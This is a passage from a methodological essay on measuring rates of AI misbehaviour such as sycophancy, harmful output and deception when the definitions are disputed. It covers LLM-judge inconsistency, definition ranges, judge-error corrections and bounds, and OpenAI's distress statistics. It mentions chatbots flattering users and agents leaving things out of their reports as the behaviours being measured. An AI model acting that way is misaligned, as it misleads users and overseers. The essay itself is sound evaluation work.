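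Zhang suggests this happens because people can reasonably disagree about whether some of these responses are harmful, such as when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition also seems a poor fit for copyright. It covers information that would enable harmful behavior, but a model that prints a whole song has arguably done the harmful thing itself. A judge has to decide whether this counts, and a small change in wording may change its decision. If so, rewording a prompt is an easy way to find gaps in a definition. But Zhang had no human labels, so the judge may simply be inconsistent about copyright. To find out, researchers could ask careful people to label the responses whose labels changed and to give their reasons.

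The rate for harassment, by contrast, didn't move at all. The judge flagged no harassment responses under any prompt, so this doesn't show that harassment is easy to define. Cybercrime is a better example of a stable category. The judge flagged 15.0% of those responses on average, close to the 17.5% for copyright, but the rate moved by only 3.5 points across the same prompts.

### Judges that bring their own definitions

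Two judge models can also apply different definitions when given identical instructions. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop assistants from deferring to a user's previously expressed beliefs, which the assistants keep in memory. In one condition, a small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, answered questions with the memories removed. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled 6.67% of the replies sycophantic, while another, GPT-4o-mini, labeled 35.30% of the same replies sycophantic.

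After reading some of the replies, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the judges treated hedging differently from one another. A reply that neither endorses nor refutes a false belief is sycophantic if failing to refute the belief counts as partial agreement, but not if sycophancy requires endorsement. The narrow and middle definitions in the example of the 10,000 conversations differ on the same point, and the instructions seem to have left each judge to decide it alone.

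Some of the gap came from GPT-4o-mini's labeling errors. One model, when asked about camels, replied that people wrongly believe the humps store water, when they mostly store fat. GPT-4o-mini labeled this answer both as correct and as endorsing the misconception. It gave this contradictory pair of labels to 11.6% of answers to factual questions, while the other two judges almost never did. The pair accounted for 16% of GPT-4o-mini's sycophancy labels on those questions. If the same share applied to the 35.30%, removing it would leave about 30%, still more than four times the other judge's rate. So hedging may well explain much of the gap, but nobody has measured how much, and Sharma and colleagues did not settle the disputed replies independently.

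Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar mixture. They gave six judge models the same questions about the same responses. The judges were fairly close on whether responses to requests about violence and crime were safe. On a second set, which included requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most responses unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That is a defensible definition of "unsafe", but Haiku's verdicts on the same response in different languages matched only about 80% of the time, so it wasn't applying any definition very reliably.

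Spelling out the definition may not fix this, because judge models often don't follow it, at least for safety. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judge models a standard safety policy and then two altered ones. Under the first altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under the second, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, even a request for help resources. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of the labels, when more than 15% should have changed.

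An evaluator who used such a judge to recompute a rate could publish a definition range that was much too narrow and wrongly reassure readers that the rate depends very little on the definition. The danger may be smaller for sycophancy than for safety, where companies train models heavily on their own policies. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their labels more than twice as often when asked to sort prompts into classes "1" and "2", with the same criteria but no mention of safety. This is another reason to ask judges plain questions about a reply, such as whether it corrects the user's mistake, without using the word "sycophantic". Before trusting the range, the evaluator should also hand-label some items on which the definitions give different answers and check whether the judge's labels change when they should.

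### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose a developer has two candidates to replace the chatbot in the example, and measures all three on the same kind of conversations.

| Definition | Current version | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow: endorses the mistake | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Middle: also counts hedging | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Broad: also counts lengthy comfort | 10% | 9% | 12% |

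The definition range is 1% to 10% for the current version and 0.5% to 9% for candidate 1. Although the ranges overlap almost entirely, we can tell that candidate 1 is less sycophantic because its rate is lower on every row. To get the opposite result, one would have to apply a broader definition to candidate 1 than to the current version, and no reviewer's view of sycophancy changes with the chatbot. Any weighted average of the three rates is also lower for candidate 1.

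Candidate 2 endorses mistakes half as often as the current version and hedges a little less, but it comforts users at length in 9% of conversations instead of 6%. Whether it is less sycophantic depends on whether that comfort counts as sycophancy. Averaging across definitions doesn't settle this, because candidate 2's average is slightly lower than the current version's with panel A's mix of definitions (3.55% against 3.7%) but higher with panel B's (7.0% against 6.4%).

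Even for candidate 1, the size of the improvement depends on the definition. The rate falls by half under the narrow definition, by a quarter under the middle one and by a tenth under the broad one. Candidate 1 is less sycophantic under all three, but a press release announcing that the company had halved sycophancy would be true only under the narrow definition.

Zhang's experiment, which varied prompts rather than definitions, has real cases of both kinds. DeepSeek V3's range overlaps heavily with GLM-5's, but DeepSeek V3 had the higher harmful rate under all 12 prompts. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of those two differed between prompts in 83.6% of the samples, and the order of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed in 67.9%. A summary statistic can easily hide these reversals. The average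 Kendall's tau between the rankings (1 means identical order) was 0.89, because most pairs kept their order and only some in the middle were unstable.

An evaluator can say without qualification that one system misbehaves less than another only if its rate is lower on every definition in the list and each difference is too large to be sampling error. If the order varies by definition, the claim should name the definition or, better, the behavior. "Candidate 2 endorses users' mistakes less often but comforts them more" is more useful than "more sycophantic" or "less sycophantic". This rule covers only the definitions checked, since another definition between the middle and broad ones could still reverse the order.

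Sharma and colleagues followed a version of this rule with their judges. They compared a filter that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory with a simpler method that rewrites all of them. The filter had the lower average sycophancy rate in 24 of 32 comparisons, but the judges disagreed about which method had the lower rate in 15 of the 32, so the researchers did not claim that the filter was better. They also adjusted a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy, and all three judges found a reduction, of between 2.0 and 6.0 points. The researchers acknowledge that, with about 150 replies, this difference could have been chance.

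### When the definition changes between reports

A trend needs the same care as a comparison, and it is easier to get wrong because the two rates usually appear in separate documents. Suppose the sycophancy rate falls by one percentage point between a developer's current version and candidate 1, from 10% to 9% under the broad definition and from 4% to 3% under the middle one. If the developer reports the current version under the broad definition and, a year later, candidate 1 under the middle definition, the rate appears to fall by 70%, from 10% to 3%. Six of those seven points disappeared because the developer stopped counting comfort. Had it switched from the middle definition to the broad one, the rate would have appeared to rise from 4% to 9% despite the improvement.

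There can be good reasons to change a definition, as Berlin and Swanda had when they revised their harassment rulebook, and keeping a bad one just to make a chart consistent would be a mistake. When a developer changes a definition, it can publish the new system's rate under both the old and the new one. Readers can then compare the rate under the old definition with earlier results, and use the rate under the new definition as a baseline for next year. This takes little extra work, since the developer only has to run the old instructions on the new sample. Relabeling the old conversations under the new definition would be even better, because it would extend the new series backward, but a company may have had to delete them to protect its users' privacy.

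Replacing the judge model can also change the definition, even if the instructions stay the same. In Sharma and colleagues' data, a developer that switched judges could have reported that sycophancy had risen fivefold or fallen by four fifths, depending on the direction of the switch, in identical replies. Companies often replace their models, so this problem may be more common than deliberate changes to the definition. The remedy is again to run both judges on one set of conversations before retiring the old one.

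### Who chooses the list

A critic might say that this method just moves the problem, because the evaluator now chooses a list of definitions instead of a single one, and the list determines the range. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman take this objection seriously in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, although Gelman helped to invent multiverse analysis. They describe two groups of researchers who each ran many analyses of the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The first group concluded that any association was small. The second, which disputed some of the first group's choices, concluded that there was a substantial negative association for girls who use social media.

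The critic is right that the evaluator chooses which definitions to list. But an evaluator who publishes one rate has also chosen a definition, and readers can't see what was left out. Steegen et al. accept that their own method is subjective and reply that reporting a single combination of reasonable options is "much more misleading". In the dispute about teenagers, the second group could identify the choices it disagreed with and show what difference they made, which people arguing about a single published number usually don't manage to do.

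An evaluator can also make the list of definitions depend less on their own choices. Steegen et al. took their options, where possible, from earlier papers by the researchers whose work they were checking, so those researchers would find it hard to call them unreasonable. Erkinjuntti et al. used diagnostic systems that doctors already relied on. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) notes that researchers can still add or omit options selectively and proposes asking a crowd to supply them. For a sycophancy rate, a company could ask outside critics, therapists and ordinary users to nominate definitions before it labels anything. If it also releases the answers to the simple questions about each reply, anyone can compute the rate under another definition that uses the same features.

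### Weak definitions

A few bad definitions can also change the result a great deal. Suppose someone adds a definition of sycophancy that counts every reply opening with "Great question!", and this gives 45%. The range grows from 1%–10% to 1%–45%, which helps a company that wants its rate to look unknowable. A company that wants a low figure can leave out the broad definition, which cuts the range to 1%–4%. Or it can keep the broad definition and add seven slight variations on the narrow one, each giving 1%. This leaves the range at 1%–10% but cuts the average across definitions from 5% to 2.2%. Rohrer and colleagues relay a warning about an "illusion of probability", in which people assume that a result that turns up often in a multiverse is more likely to be correct. Here, eight of the ten definitions give 1%, but only because they are versions of the same idea.

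Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly flawed analyses can outnumber sound ones. If an analysis involves five yes-or-no choices and only one option in each is sound, 31 of the 32 combinations are flawed. They simulated a study with a true effect of 0.20 and ran 1,216 analyses that a researcher might include without much thought. The median estimate was 0.01. When they kept only the analyses they could justify, two sets of six remained.

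Every definition needs a reason for being on the list. A good test, from Short and colleagues, is whether an analysis would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper. The "Great question!" definition fails because nobody would publish a sycophancy rate based on it alone. The narrow, middle and broad definitions could all pass. The test involves judgment, so people will disagree about some definitions, and the evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each one as well as the range. A reader who rejects the broad definition can then exclude it and use the remaining range of 1% to 4%.

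Del Giudice and Gangestad would go further and allow only equivalent options into one multiverse, meaning options expected to measure the same thing about equally well. Rival definitions would rarely qualify. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones and argue that defensible options are enough if the aim is to show how much results vary across accepted practice, which is closer to the aim here. But when the definitions are not equivalent, an average or median of their rates has no clear meaning, and the evaluator has to be careful about which definitions to include in the same range.

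Rates of deception defined by intent and by effect probably shouldn't share a range, because they answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect different questions to have the same answer. They cite a critique of a large political science multiverse analysis, in which much of the variation disappeared once the critic fixed a single question and removed the analyses that didn't address it. An evaluator who combined both kinds of deception in a range of, say, 0.5% to 8% would make the results look more uncertain than they are. It would be clearer to publish two rates, one for intentional deception and one for misleading statements, each with its own range to reflect borderline questions, such as how much a coding agent can leave out of its report before the report becomes misleading.

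## What the ends of a reported range mean

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot's sycophancy rate is "between 1% and 10%". At least four calculations could produce that range, and readers can't tell from the range alone which one the developer used.

| Kind of range | What the ends are | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Limits that allow for the luck of the sample | Labeling errors and other definitions |
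| Judge-accuracy bound | Lowest and highest rates that fit what the evaluator knows about the judge's errors | Other definitions and, unless added, sampling error |
| Definition range | Rates under the narrowest and broadest listed definitions | Unlisted definitions and, unless added, sampling and judge errors |
| Vote-based floor and ceiling | Share of items that every reader flags, and share that at least one flags | Readers nobody hired, slips, and the reasons for the votes |

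A confidence interval shrinks with more conversations, and a judge-accuracy bound shrinks when people check more of the judge's labels. A definition range narrows only when someone rules out a definition. A vote-based range usually widens as the evaluator hires more readers, so a wide one can be a sign of careful work.

### Floors and ceilings from readers' votes

In the invented sample of 10,000 conversations, all of the panel's readers would flag 40, and some but not all would flag another 960, so the floor is 0.4% and the ceiling is 10%. If the readers between them hold every admissible definition and apply their definitions without error, the floor counts the conversations that are sycophantic on all of those definitions, which a supervaluationist would call the settled cases.

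Few evaluators can ask the whole panel. With three readers per conversation, all three flag a conversation with probability $p^3$, and at least one flags it with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. The expected counts are:

| Reader share | Conversations | All three flag it | At least one flags it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 700 | 18.9 | 459.9 |
| 60% | 200 | 43.2 | 187.2 |
| 90% | 60 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| 100% | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
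| **Total** | **1,000** | **145.8** | **747.0** |

Dividing by 10,000 gives a range of 1.46% to 7.47%. It is narrower than the panel's range at both ends, because three readers sometimes happen to agree about a disputed conversation.

The floor is the share of conversations that every reader flags, and the ceiling is the share that at least one reader flags. Adding a reader can therefore lower the floor or raise the ceiling, but can't move either in the other direction. The last two columns below show what happens if each reader also gives the wrong answer by accident on 2% of conversations.

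| Readers per conversation | Floor | Ceiling | Floor with slips | Ceiling with slips |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.24% | 4.24% | 6.07% | 6.07% |
| 3 | 1.46% | 7.47% | 1.42% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 9.80% | 0.51% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 0.47% | 9.99% | 0.32% | 39.9% |
| Whole panel | 0.40% | 10.0% | 0% | 100% |

If an evaluator hires only one reader, the range has zero width and the result looks perfectly certain. A large panel whose readers occasionally make mistakes gives a range too wide to be useful, because at least one reader will eventually wrongly flag each conversation. Ends based on votes mean little unless the evaluator publishes the number of readers and has some way of catching their mistakes.

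*Tiny Moves* (2026) used such a floor. Two people checked a judge model's work, and the researchers counted an error as present only if both had flagged it independently. This is a conservative standard, as the researchers intended. On the invented sample, the same rule would give 2.24%, and requiring a third reader to agree would lower that to 1.46%.

Even with perfect readers, a vote-based range can differ from a definition range. If the panel's readers are equally strict and disagree only over which conversations to flag, the definition range has almost no width, but the vote-based range still runs from 0.4% to 10%. The dementia study by Erkinjuntti et al. shows a real difference of this kind, since 1.1% of people had dementia under all six diagnostic systems but no single system gave a rate below 3.1%.

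*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a related limit on learning from labels. If the instructions allow two labels for some items, and the labels don't show which reading of the instructions applies, any method of learning from them has a worst-case error rate of at least half the share of such items. Collecting more labels doesn't lower this limit. If both labels are allowed for all 960 disputed conversations, which make up 9.6% of the sample, the limit is 4.8%.

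This worst case lets each disputed item be labeled either way independently, but a coherent definition wouldn't allow every combination. Anahtarci also uses one model's probabilities to decide which labels are admissible, and those probabilities turned out to be fragile. In a test with a small model, one prompt showed measurable ambiguity but a paraphrase of it showed none. So the experiment doesn't measure how much people would disagree.

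### Correcting a judge against a stated definition

Solving the earlier formula for a judge model's raw rate gives the true share, $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{w + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of items the judge flags. This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the false alarms expected if there were no true cases, and the denominator adjusts for the cases the judge misses.

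The correction can't start until someone defines what counts as a case, because calculating a judge's sensitivity or specificity requires gold labels, and producing those labels requires that definition.

Suppose a judge flags 5% of conversations. People then label a sample under a narrow definition of sycophancy, and against those labels the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96. The corrected rate is

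$$\frac{0.05+0.96-1}{0.95+0.96-1} = \frac{0.01}{0.91} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Another team labels the same sample under a broad definition. Now the judge misses more than half of the true cases but raises few false alarms, with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.995. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.05+0.995-1}{0.45+0.995-1} = \frac{0.045}{0.445} \approx 10.1\%.$$

Both teams did the arithmetic correctly. In 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 500. About 104 of those flags are correct under the narrow definition and about 455 under the broad one. The judge and the chatbot are the same in both cases, so the difference of about 350 flags comes from the definition. A note that a rate is "corrected for judge error" therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is whose labels were used to define an error.

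*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. When experts review the labeling model's false positives, they typically find borderline content and rarely find harmless content. Pinterest reasonably counts these false positives as errors because it wants the estimate to follow the written policy strictly. Under a slightly broader policy, many of them would count as violations, and the model's measured specificity would rise.

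### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides any error in the numerator by J. In the example, J is 0.91 under the narrow definition and 0.445 under the broad one, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's flagged share moves the narrow rate by 1.1 points and the broad rate by 2.2.

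The correction can be nearly useless when the judge is weak. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, which makes J 0.2. Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives. The researchers also used two judge models to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another, with gold labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The average Rogan–Gladen interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100.

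Three alternatives gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide on the same data. One of them, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the average human label in the gold-labeled sample and uses the judge's labels only to reduce the noise in that average. If the judge is poor, its labels have little effect on the estimate. This makes the method a better choice when the gold labels are a random sample of the traffic. Like the older correction, though, it estimates the rate under whatever definition the human labelers used.

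Comparisons between two AI systems can be even further off, because a judge may grade one more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example using biology questions, on which Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. A developer who compares a new chatbot with an old one therefore needs gold labels for both and a judge that is accurate enough.

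When a behavior is rare, the judge may flag fewer items than its false-alarm rate predicts, which makes the numerator, and so the corrected rate, negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. GPT-5.4's specificity was 0.968, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%, and the corrected rate was set to zero whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. Such a zero means that false alarms could account for all the flags, but it does not show that there were no cases.

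Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the views the model flags are false alarms. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction fails when a judge catches nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. With a sensitivity of 0 and no false alarms, the correction becomes 0 divided by 0, so the check's output is consistent with any defect rate. This case was extreme because nobody had connected the check to the judge model's quality scores, so it failed a conversation only if the agent broke down or tripped a fixed test. Where the check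 does report some failures, the researchers estimate that the true number is three to six times higher, which they treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

### What a roughly known judge can establish

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that an evaluator without gold labels can learn nothing about prevalence from agreement among several judge models alone. Their proof allows the models' errors to be related in any way. Judge models often learn from similar data, so they may share mistakes.

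Suppose three judges agree on every conversation and flag 5% of them. Perhaps all three are perfect and the rate is 5%. But perhaps all three react to exclamation marks, which are equally common in sycophantic and honest replies. In that case the rate could be 0%, 50% or anything else, and the evaluator would see exactly the same labels. In general, the observed pattern of votes is a mixture,

$$\text{observed pattern} = (1-\theta)\times\text{pattern among non-cases} + \theta\times\text{pattern among cases}.$$

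If the two patterns on the right are identical, the equation holds for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. Econometricians would then call $\theta$ *unidentified*, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't determine it. Assuming that true cases get at least as many flags as non-cases doesn't help, because the patterns could still be equal.

Outside evidence about the judge's accuracy does help, even if it is only rough. Let $a$ be the lowest sensitivity, and $b$ the lowest specificity, that the judge could plausibly have. The judge flags at least a fraction $a$ of the true cases, so $w \ge a\theta$. At most it flags all the true cases and a fraction $1-b$ of the rest, so $w \le \theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)$. Rearranging the two inequalities gives

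$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{w+b-1}{b}\right) \le \theta \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{w}{a}\right).$$

Suppose gold labels show that the judge that flags 5% of conversations has a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.98 under the middle definition, which counts both endorsing a mistake and hedging about it. The floor is $0.03/0.98$, or about 3.1%, which is the true rate if the judge catches every case and has the lowest allowed specificity. The ceiling is $0.05/0.8$, or 6.25%, which is the true rate if the judge raises no false alarms and has the lowest allowed sensitivity. If the evaluator knew that sensitivity was exactly 0.8 and specificity exactly 0.98, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 3.8%.

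The floor falls to zero once the judge flags no more than $1-b$ of the items, here 2%, because every flag could then be a false alarm. This is normal for rare behavior. For example, Williams and colleagues found unsafe hate content in 0.039% of GPT-5.4's production turns. A floor above zero would require showing that the judge's specificity is above 99.961%. Even if the judge made no mistakes, that would take about 7,700 gold-labeled non-cases, because zero errors in $n$ trials rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above roughly $3/n$. The ceiling is much easier to establish, because if sensitivity is at least 0.8, the rate can't be above 0.049%, whatever the specificity.

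Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried their bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65.0% toxic. Three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) had labeled the same responses. Based on each model's measured accuracy, the bounds on the toxic share were 49.7% to 70.7%. Those accuracies were themselves estimates, and allowing for their uncertainty widened the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. If the researchers had recorded only how many models flagged each response, not which ones, the first range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%. Saving every judge's label separately is therefore worthwhile.

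The same data show why agreement among models is a poor substitute for a bound. All three models flagged 18.5% of the responses, and at least one flagged 65.2%. The experts' rate was almost exactly at the top of that range, so using the midpoint of 42% as a best guess would have been much too low. Unanimous verdicts were also unreliable. All three models flagged 4.3% of the responses that the experts considered non-toxic, and all three passed 14.2% of those the experts considered toxic.

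These bounds also assume that all the judges' answers about a reply share a single true label. The authors remark that this doesn't hold if the prompts ask substantively different questions. Suppose an evaluator asks a judge whether a reply endorses the user's mistake, then whether it comforts the user at length, and pools the answers as repeated measurements of sycophancy. The formula will still produce a floor and a ceiling, but they won't be limits on anything. Each question needs its own gold labels and bounds.

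### Combining the layers

The sources of uncertainty can be combined if the evaluator finishes the statistics for one definition before comparing it with another. For each definition, people produce gold labels, the evaluator measures the judge against them, and the corrected rate gets an interval that covers both the sample of conversations and the sample of gold labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

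$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{w(1-w)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations the judge labeled. The judge's specificity, $s_0$, is measured on $m_0$ gold-labeled non-cases, and its sensitivity, $s_1$, is measured on $m_1$ gold-labeled cases. Suppose the judge labeled 10,000 conversations and, for each definition, people supplied 2,000 non-cases and 200 cases.

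| Definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.8% | 2.9% to 4.8% |
| Broad | 0.45 | 0.995 | 10.1% | 8.2% to 12.1% |
| **Envelope** | | | | **0.1% to 12.1%** |

The *envelope* runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit of the intervals. An evaluator who knows only the judge's worst plausible accuracy can calculate bounds from it, widen them for sampling error, and take the envelope of those bounds instead.

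The 95% in the table refers to sampling. If someone repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals in each row would contain the rate under that row's definition. The envelope therefore contains the rate under any one definition on the list at least that often. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that "the sycophancy rate" is between 0.1% and 12.1%, because nobody drew the definition at random and there may be no such rate.

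Values near the middle of the envelope are not more likely than those near the ends. The midpoint, 6.1%, lies in the gap between 4.8% and 8.2%, outside all three intervals. Treating the spread between definitions as another standard error and adding it to the others would also be a mistake, because it produces a bell curve centered on a rate that none of the definitions gives. Anyone who wants probabilities has to assign weights to the definitions, and should publish those weights as a judgment because the data contain no information about them.

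### Too wide to use, and what may narrow it

Whether a range of 0.1% to 12.1% is too wide depends on the decision. If the developer has promised to withdraw a chatbot whose sycophancy rate is above 15%, the chatbot can stay, because the whole range is below that limit. If the limit is 5%, the chatbot passes under the narrow and middle definitions and fails under the broad one. More data would not help, since each definition's interval is already entirely above or below 5%, so the developer has to decide whether lengthy comfort counts as sycophancy.

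If the limit is 1% and the developer cares only about the narrow definition, more data would help, because the interval of 0.1% to 2.1% includes the limit. According to the variance formula, about 80% of the variance in the narrow rate comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so gold-labeling more non-cases would help far more than running the judge on more conversations. For the broad rate, about 65% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, so the developer would need more gold-labeled cases.

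The range can also legitimately narrow if a stated purpose makes some definitions irrelevant, or if obtaining missing information, such as an agent's logs, settles some of the disputed items.

Extra assumptions can narrow a range too, and some are much safer than others. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2021) compares two sets of assumptions about early COVID-19 data. With no assumptions about untested people, prevalence could be as high as 100%. An earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari had assumed, among other things, that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. This modest-sounding assumption implies that at least 10% of the people who tested negative were infected, even if every test came back negative, and that no data could bring the upper limit on prevalence below 40%.

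Stoye instead assumed that the test detected between 70% and 95% of infections, which medical studies supported, and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as anyone else. Neither assumption fixes the prevalence in advance, and together they were enough to show that by mid-April 2020 the virus's fatality rate in Italy was well above flu's.

Evaluators can apply the same test to their own assumptions. If they assume that the judge catches at least 80% of sycophantic replies, other people can check that claim with gold labels. But assuming that at least 5% of the replies the judge passes are sycophantic guarantees a rate of nearly 5% before anyone has looked at a conversation.

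Even well-founded limits on a judge's accuracy make an estimate steadier at the risk of biasing it. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within limits calculated from the gold labels. This reduced the mean squared error of their estimates by up to about 9%. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident labels separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when gold labels were scarce. The estimate is biased if the limits are so tight that they exclude the judge's real error rates, so an evaluator who uses such limits should publish them.

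Testing the judge only on items that people agree about is the easiest way to get a range that is too narrow. A judge usually does better on clear cases than on contested ones, so this kind of test raises $a$ and $b$ and pulls the two bounds together, even though the traffic that the rate describes still includes contested conversations. Pooling the human labels into one answer per item can also hide the problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, this conventional method often makes judge models appear to match or surpass people. A fair test of the judge needs a gold-labeled sample that includes contested items in their normal proportion, with each item labeled under the definition that the rate will name.

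## How published figures have handled disputed labels

Outsiders usually can't recompute a rate that a developer measured from its own users' conversations, because those conversations are private. They have to rely on what the developer publishes about the unit it counted, the definition, the labelers and the errors it allowed for. Many people see the figure only in a news report that leaves out most of this information.

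### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of distress when they talk to ChatGPT. Like a misbehavior rate, these estimates depend on disputed labels, though they describe users rather than the assistant's conduct.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
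| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% covers users whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The 0.05% covers messages under a broader definition, which includes explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts adds to the message figure but not to the user figure, so the share of users under the broader definition is probably above 0.15%.

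OpenAI warned that these numbers "may change materially" as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behavior changes, and that later measurements may not be comparable. It also noted that some users appear in more than one category, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. But it published each estimate as a single value with no range, so readers can't tell whether a material change would mean 0.08% or 0.3%.

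OpenAI explains in a footnote that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. The post doesn't give the system's error rates, which matter a great deal for something this rare. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and handled about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 22 per user. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, false alarms on one in 32,000 messages, each from a different user, would produce the whole 0.07%.

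Better detection wouldn't settle every case. If someone writes that they have slept three hours in two days and have never felt so brilliant, one clinician may see a possible sign of mania, while another may see a student trying to meet a deadline.

OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies to people in serious distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. We can't infer from this how often they would agree about which users show signs of psychosis, because judging a reply is a different task from judging a user's mental state.

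The 71% to 77% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how common undesirable replies were. If clinicians labeled half the replies undesirable, Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If they labeled only a fifth undesirable, alpha would be about 0.09 to 0.28, and the low end of that range is not much better than chance. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so agreement on ordinary ones could well be higher.

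The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. That can be a real improvement even if they disagree on a quarter of the replies, because a strict clinician and a lenient one may both find fewer bad replies. Publishing the reduction separately for each clinician would have shown whether this happened.

OpenAI also estimated that its update cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic, depending on the topic, but it didn't say how common such replies had been. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a mental health test, the share of replies with disallowed content fell from 72.7% before the update to 7.4% after it. But OpenAI built that test around cases its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

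### How the distress figures spread

Journalists quickly turned the percentages into numbers of people. *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025) applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Gizmodo did the same and got about 1.2 million. For a related figure, it noted that it was assuming OpenAI's user count was correct. The user count was probably the most reliable number in the calculation. A 10% error in it would change the result by 120,000 people, while changing the boundary between "explicit" and "implicit" could change it by far more.

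Gizmodo also wrote that the 0.15% of users accounted for the 0.05% of messages, or nine million messages a week. This wrongly links two figures based on different definitions, although OpenAI had made the mistake easy to make by putting both in one sentence.

Other reports misdescribed what the figures measured. Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, began with "A staggering 1.2million people a week" who discuss taking their own lives with ChatGPT, but OpenAI had estimated how many users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. People can discuss suicidal thoughts without planning anything, and a detection system can misread a message, so the number of people who fit Moore's description could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

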